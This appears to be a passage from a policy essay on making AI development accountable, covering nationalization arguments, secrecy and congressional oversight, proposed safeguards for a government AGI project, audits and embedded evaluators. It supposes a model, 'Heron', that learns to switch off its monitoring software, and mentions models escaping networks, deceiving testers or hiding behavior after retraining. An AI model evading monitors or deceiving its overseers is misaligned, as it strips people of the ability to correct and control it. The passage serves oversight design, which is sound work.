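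The Anthropic dispute touched on both sides of this problem. A would-be dictator today needs people to carry out mass surveillance and operate weapons, so limits on AI mass surveillance and autonomous weapons also limit coups. Michael's memo also warned that Claude could be a black box with "hidden biases or backdoors". This concern about secret loyalties is sensible for any model, although Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had installed any biases or backdoors.

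### Executives nobody elected

Taimur Baig, chief economist at the bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, think the power of AI companies is a reason to nationalize parts of the industry. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* restates their case to answer it. The two economists argue that a few companies are building systems on which whole economies may depend, that wealth on that scale tends to become political power, and that public ownership would interrupt this. They also argue that the public deserves a share of the profits because it paid for much of the early research and produced the data that the models learn from.

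People inside frontier AI companies struggle to restrain their leaders. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't remove him. Americans can at least vote out a president's party, and the Constitution limits a president to two elected terms.

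Someone who approves of Anthropic's two limits might still agree with Baig and Annett, because the next chief executive could drop both without asking the public. A company could also use its models to influence elections, spy on rivals or plan a coup of its own, and officials might find out too late. For this reason, Davidson and his colleagues include company leaders among the possible plotters.

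The Business Times replies that governments can restrict access to uranium but not to software that has already spread, and that state laboratories would probably be slower and less capable. But it accepts that the case for public ownership is strongest for frontier models, and concludes that the state must "hold the keys" to the few systems capable of a meltdown. There is therefore less disagreement about frontier AI than the article's rejection of nationalization suggests.

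A bigger problem is that the public can own a company without controlling it. If citizens owned OpenAI through the government, the president's appointees would probably run it, and they might be no more willing than Sam Altman to explain a failed safety test. The argument for public ownership is strongest if Congress and voters can see what those appointees do.

Altman has said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this didn't seem very likely. Futurism reported the remark soon after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The remark is notable because Altman would lose power under such a project, but it doesn't commit him to anything. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, has warned that AI companies will bring nationalization on themselves if they both threaten people's jobs and refuse to help the military.

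In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full government ownership of the AI industry and smaller public stakes, because he thinks both assume that AI is too important to leave to competition. He thinks a government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that this would slow innovation and threaten free speech. He prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

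Thierer's point about speech looks stronger after Lin's ruling. Officials who tried to ruin a company for criticizing them could have done so more easily if they had also appointed its board. Thierer's faith in competition is less convincing at the frontier, where only a handful of companies can afford to compete.

### What classification does to public checks

Members of Congress can see classified information without a security clearance, but their staff need one. For the most sensitive military programs, the Pentagon can brief only the senior members of a few committees. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned of a secret warrantless surveillance program in such a briefing. He wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that, as neither a technician nor a lawyer, he couldn't evaluate the program without consulting his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the public didn't learn of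 the program until late 2005. A senator briefed in secret on Heron would have the same trouble evaluating it, and probably more.

Judges can examine secret evidence privately, but they don't always do so. In 1948 an Air Force bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians aboard sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The family of one victim obtained the report decades later. It described maintenance failures and contained very little about the secret equipment, but courts still declined to reopen the case.

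Courts check power better when the law requires openness and outsiders know enough to sue. In November 2026 three watchdog groups sued over Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future weapons co-led by Elon Musk, whose company also sells AI to the Pentagon. The judge called the panel "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to keep its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The groups could sue because they knew about the panel, which Hegseth had announced.

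Classification hinders inspectors general less than other overseers, because they work inside agencies and usually have clearances. In 2004, the CIA's inspector general finished a critical report on the agency's program for interrogating prisoners, which was still running. Most of the text that is now public wasn't released until 2009. Inspectors general also depend on presidents for their jobs. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

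Employees of intelligence agencies can legally take complaints to Congress through an inspector general. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general told congressional committees that it existed, and it became public within weeks. An engineer who gives classified information to a newspaper has much less protection. She could go to prison, and courts have generally not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public. Her agency could also revoke her clearance, and courts rarely review that decision.

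The press can still publish. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But reporters need a source willing to take those risks, and editors may defer to officials. The New York Times held its story on warrantless surveillance for about a year after the government said publication would harm national security.

In the Anthropic dispute, Amodei could tell the public which two limits he was defending because neither was secret. If he had refused because of classified test results, he couldn't have described them, and voters would have heard only that an AI company was defying the military.

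### Which checks does a private company face?

Congress can summon AI executives to public hearings and subpoena their records. Customers, shareholders and competitors can sue, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. Musk's case against OpenAI made public sworn testimony from its former chief scientist, including his doubts about Altman's honesty. A company normally can't block such evidence by claiming state secrets, though it can pay the other side to settle or ask a judge to seal trade secrets.

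Private companies have no inspectors general. Auditors and directors do some of the same work, but the company usually chooses and pays them. Employees who talk to reporters may lose their jobs or money. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company ended the practice after journalists exposed it. California now protects some AI employees who report serious risks to the authorities.

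Citizens can use the Freedom of Information Act to request documents from a federal agency but not from OpenAI. An agency also has a public budget, an inspector general and auditors who report to Congress. So an unclassified government laboratory would face more public checks than any AI company does now, though classifying its work would remove many of them.

A private contractor doing classified work can be the hardest of all to check. Suppose a company builds Heron for the Pentagon, and Heron fails a secret test there. If a reporter asks for the results and the contract, the Pentagon may reply that the results are classified and the contract contains trade secrets. The company can refuse to discuss either, and the engineer who ran the test could lose her job and her security clearance for answering the reporter's questions.

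## What safeguards could make a government project accountable?

A government could build strong safeguards into its own AI project, but they would work only if people outside the project could stop it and the president couldn't easily replace those people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safeguards for a project that puts American AGI development under direct government control. Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and she takes no position on whether the government should start such a project.

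### The seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse mostly wants to prevent accidents and misuse, and she leaves the danger of concentrated power for others to study. The last column of the table therefore goes beyond her proposals and lists ways that leaders determined to press ahead could defeat each feature.

| Feature | What triggers it | Who acts | How leaders could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
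| Information escalation | A quarterly date, a jump in computing power, or a listed capability | Technical staff, who report to the board, senior officials, auditors and risk team | Keep the list short, or punish people who report |
| Pause protocols | A suspected danger, or a scheduled checkpoint | Any technician can start a pause, and the board decides when a long one ends | Appoint a timid duty officer, or call the next stage routine |
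| Board with binding authority | A larger training run, or a new use for a model | Civilian technical experts | Leave seats empty, or fill them with allies |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Each checkpoint, and continuous checks | An inspector general, and a separate team that estimates the risk | Dismiss the inspector, or press the team for a lower number |
| Geopolitics division | News about a rival, or a crisis | Intelligence analysts and planners | Demand reports that a rival is close |
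| Verification project | The start of the main project | A national laboratory | Cut its budget |
| Limits on automated research | AI systems that speed up the project's own research | The board, which approves the limits | Understate how much of the work AI is doing |

The reporting rules depend heavily on where leaders set the triggers. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's policy called for new tests whenever "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more chips, had doubled. Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. As effective compute grew a hundredfold, those rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively. Project leaders who wanted to move quickly could choose the sixfold rule and truthfully say that they were following industry practice.

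### A discovery the week before a deadline

Suppose the state is training Heron, the imaginary model with the leaky filter, and the president plans to unveil it next Monday. On Tuesday a technician finds that the half-trained model has learned to switch off the software that monitors it. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, this is roughly what happens:

1. The technician asks the duty officer to halt the run. Senior staff take turns in this job, and the officer on duty stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. He needs nobody else's permission.
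2. Within an hour, she sends a written justification to the audit and risk teams.
3. If they find it credible, the report goes to the board and a senior White House or agency official a few hours later.
4. The board decides whether to extend the pause. Before training resumes, the technical team has to present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board has to accept it.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff pause the project, much as anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. A spy could abuse this power to slow the project down, but she thinks requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour would limit the damage. She also considers allowing staff only to request a pause, but that could be too slow if the danger is growing quickly.

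For urgent warnings, she would copy CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a message, but only the NSA could transmit it. She suggests that the NSA could run the AI version too, but this is risky if the agency is also waiting to use Heron.

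The technician's real difficulties probably start on Wednesday. Each day of the pause costs about $670 million if the project spends $244 billion a year, Berg and Ho's figure for a modern project on the scale of Apollo at its peak. Her manager can say that the monitoring software was faulty, which might be true, and offer to retrain Heron until the behavior disappears. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against such hasty repairs because they can teach a model to hide the behavior.

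If the board lets the run continue, the technician can file a formal dissent. Hastings-Woodhouse models this on a Nuclear Regulatory Commission process in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. The technician could appeal. A representative could also argue her case so that she remains anonymous, but if only three people ran the test, her manager will guess who complained.

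The technician's legal protection is also weak. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it is hard to show that an unfamiliar AI system poses one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That protection would help the technician only if the project couldn't take away her security clearance.

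### A board that has to say yes

The board is the most important of the seven features because most of the others only supply it with information. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give it binding authority over whether the project may train a larger model or deploy a trained one. The board would vote before training, after the first main stage of training, before anyone inside the project uses the model, and before the model gets access to new systems. It would judge only technical safety, leaving strategy to others.

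One proposal borrows its appointment rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president would nominate up to five experts, no more than three from one party, and the Senate would confirm them. When presidents leave seats on the nuclear board empty, the weapons plants keep running with less oversight. If an AI project needed its board's approval to proceed, too many empty seats would stop the project instead.

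The strength of a supermajority rule would depend heavily on whether the law counts all seats or only sitting members. If a supermajority means two thirds of five seats, the project needs four votes, and two doubters can stop it. Suppose the president leaves two seats empty. If the law counts only sitting members, two of the remaining three can approve a run over the third's objection. If it counts all five seats, the three can't approve a run even if they agree, so the president has to fill at least one seat.

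Congress could also forbid the project from spending money on a run that the board hadn't approved. Officials who knowingly break spending limits can be prosecuted, though the Justice Department, which would bring the case, answers to the president.

A more awkward problem is that the board's standard may be impossible to meet. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. She concludes that long pauses are likely and that the project should accept them. A president who had promised to beat China might instead decide that the standard was unreasonable and ask Congress to lower it. Congress would at least have to vote publicly, which most ways of defeating a safeguard would not require.

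The risk team is easier to pressure quietly. It would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, but there is no established method for doing this, so a manager who disliked an estimate of 3 percent could always find an expert who would estimate 0.3 percent. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the team to have no other job, so that its members at least gain nothing from a low estimate.

### Rivals, treaties and automated research

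The other three features would help leaders decide whether they need to hurry. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the intelligence analysts separate from the people building the AI, because the builders might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. The analysts would also prepare plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, a theft of the weights, and a coup by people inside the project. If the United States pauses, she thinks it should tell China, ideally with proof of the danger, and start negotiating a treaty.

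A treaty needs a way to detect violations. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a computer that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as any other. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a national laboratory to develop chips that limit what their owners can do with them, for example by working only with a valid license. This laboratory could require less strict security clearances than the main project and cooperate with foreigners. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when they jointly tested ways of detecting underground nuclear explosions.

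Her limits on automated research address the growing amount of work people must review as the AI improves. If AI systems made the project 30 times as fast, people would need at least 30 times as many hours to review the work, so a team of 20 reviewers would have to grow to at least 600. She wants a hard limit on the speed-up instead. Leaders could evade it fairly easily, because nobody knows exactly how fast the project would have gone without AI.

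### Other ways to organize a project

A single national project isn't the only option. The table compares five others in their typical forms.

| Structure | Who owns it | Who decides on safety | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style program | The US government and its contractors | A civilian agency | Congress and the public, apart from sensitive details |
| CERN-style laboratory | Member states | A council of member states | Scientists from the member states |
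| Intelsat-style consortium | Members that put up the capital | Members, by weighted vote | Members, who share technical data |
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | The company, under its host government's rules | The company and its regulators, and shareholders in part |
| Passive public fund | Mostly private investors | The company, within the law | Whoever the law or the funding terms allow |

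*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues for a public, civilian program modeled on Apollo that would pay for safety research, education and energy as well as AGI. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They think a secret military project would make people distrust AI, much as the association with bombs hurt nuclear power.

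Apollo's record partly supports their argument. After a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in January 1967, NASA published the report of its inquiry within three months. During hearings on the fire, senators learned that a senior NASA official had harshly criticized the spacecraft's builder more than a year earlier. But NASA was investigating itself, and a Moon rocket is much harder to steal and misuse than a set of model weights.

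CERN, the European physics laboratory, shares its work widely among its members. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) points out that an AI laboratory with staff from all over the world would struggle to keep out spies. Such a laboratory also wouldn't stop anyone from building a rival unless its members agreed to ban rivals.

The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 points, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans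 alone could delay a launch but not block it.

An AI consortium with these rules would give allies some influence over whether to train the next Heron. They would have much less influence over a training run already under way, because the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent, which would let the US defeat any motion to stop the run. In Intelsat, the US share did fall over time, and from 1973 the rules capped it at 40 percent.

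A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws on Intelsat but would give the project a monopoly on building AGI. It also aims to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The monopoly makes this more urgent because there would be no alternative project.

Bostrom prefers to keep AI in companies whose shares anyone in the world can buy. He argues that a national American project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership and influence. Under his proposal, the host government could still block dangerous products or halt development, but it would promise not to seize the company. He suggests giving several foreign countries electronic keys to the American data centers, so that enough of those countries acting together could shut the machines down if the government broke its promise.

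The United States has already moved toward Bostrom's model, since Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026, and foreign state funds own some of them. But small shareholders have no say over when an AI model is safe to release. For that decision, Bostrom's model relies on government regulation, which his paper mostly leaves aside. His model spreads the profits and makes seizure harder, but it would also need something like Hastings-Woodhouse's board.

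A passive public fund changes even less, because it gives citizens a share of the profits but no control over safety. Kalash suggests that when a state provides computing power or other help, it could ask companies not only for shares but also to pay for safety testing and give researchers access to their models.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois has passed the first American law requiring outside audits of large AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million. From January 1, 2028, they must hire an auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and its fee can't depend on the result.

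The company must let the auditor read unredacted documents, but it can restrict the reading to its premises and forbid note-taking. It then has 30 days to publish the audit report. It can remove trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models.

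Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audits in the Illinois law "safety audits", but under that law, as under the White House accord, auditors check a company's procedures rather than whether its models are safe. An auditor would therefore be more likely to catch a company that skipped its tests than one that designed poor tests.

In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors, because financial auditors rarely understand AI safety and AI researchers rarely have auditing experience. The penalties are also small. The maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, which is 0.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers and a negligible share for OpenAI.

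Illinois's law would not cover a federal laboratory that trained its own model, because it defines a developer as a "person" and limits that word to nongovernmental bodies. Federal law similarly exempts the Energy Department's reactors from licensing. A private contractor would still need an audit, but the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government".

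### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. By late November, both companies had begun to act on their promises.

Anthropic has given six researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, but METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Lower-tier evaluators get less access, and some still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

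These terms may have been hard to negotiate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had objected to this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. METR looks like a better choice, but six people are very few for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that the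 six will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

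Employees also have to feel free to talk to the evaluators. Soon after the promises, OpenAI fired three people on the grounds that they had mishandled sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

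### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has also proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. This would be earlier than usual, since Feakins and colleagues describe safety cases as arguments for deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* had already suggested using them for decisions about development as well as release.

A safety case for training has to show that continuing to train the model is safe, rather than that the public could use it safely. With Heron half trained, the company would need to show that another month of training couldn't end with Heron escaping from its network or deceiving its testers. The evidence might include an inspection of the network, tests of the latest version, and a plan for stopping if Heron's hacking skills suddenly improved.

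Apollo's work at OpenAI could supply part of such a safety case. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training didn't reward the model for working against its developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI describes the evaluators' work as "complementing our safety cases", which suggests that OpenAI is writing safety cases, but not that any outsider can halt training by rejecting one. Hastings-Woodhouse's design does give outsiders a vote.

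### Could cleared inspectors replace open scrutiny?

A secret project could admit inspectors who have security clearances but don't work for the people they inspect. A rough calculation suggests they could do much of the work of open scrutiny. Suppose Heron has a hidden flaw, and any outside researcher who studies it for a year has a 2 percent chance of finding it. With 200 researchers working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

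1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Six inspectors who were no better placed than the outsiders would find the flaw only 11 percent of the time. But inspectors could read the code, study the weights and question the engineers. If that made each of them ten times as likely to succeed, their combined chance would be:

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

About 18 such inspectors would match the 200 outsiders. These figures are invented, and real inspectors aren't independent, since they read the same briefings and may share the same blind spots. An outsider found a flaw in a part of the Clipper chip that the five invited experts hadn't reported on. Still, a large and varied team with full access could plausibly catch most of the flaws that experts know how to look for.

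The project shouldn't control its inspectors' budget, choose their tests or be able to revoke their clearances. The inspectors would need the power to stop work, or direct access to a board that had it. Terms like METR's at Anthropic would also suit them well, allowing them to publish a verdict without the dangerous details and say publicly if they thought officials had removed too much.

A clearance doesn't help much if officials decide how much its holder may know. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that even they received little information. Harry Truman, who had been vice president, learned of it only after he became president.

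Even excellent inspectors couldn't reproduce what happens when millions of people use a model for purposes nobody planned. A small trial with ordinary users could help, but only if the project let some version of Heron out of its secure site. Inspectors also couldn't replace victims who are free to speak up, as Hugging Face did.

Inspectors also have no special authority to decide how much danger is acceptable. They might conclude that the next version of Heron has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the president might accept that risk to stay ahead of China. Voters might disagree, but they could object only if they knew the estimate.
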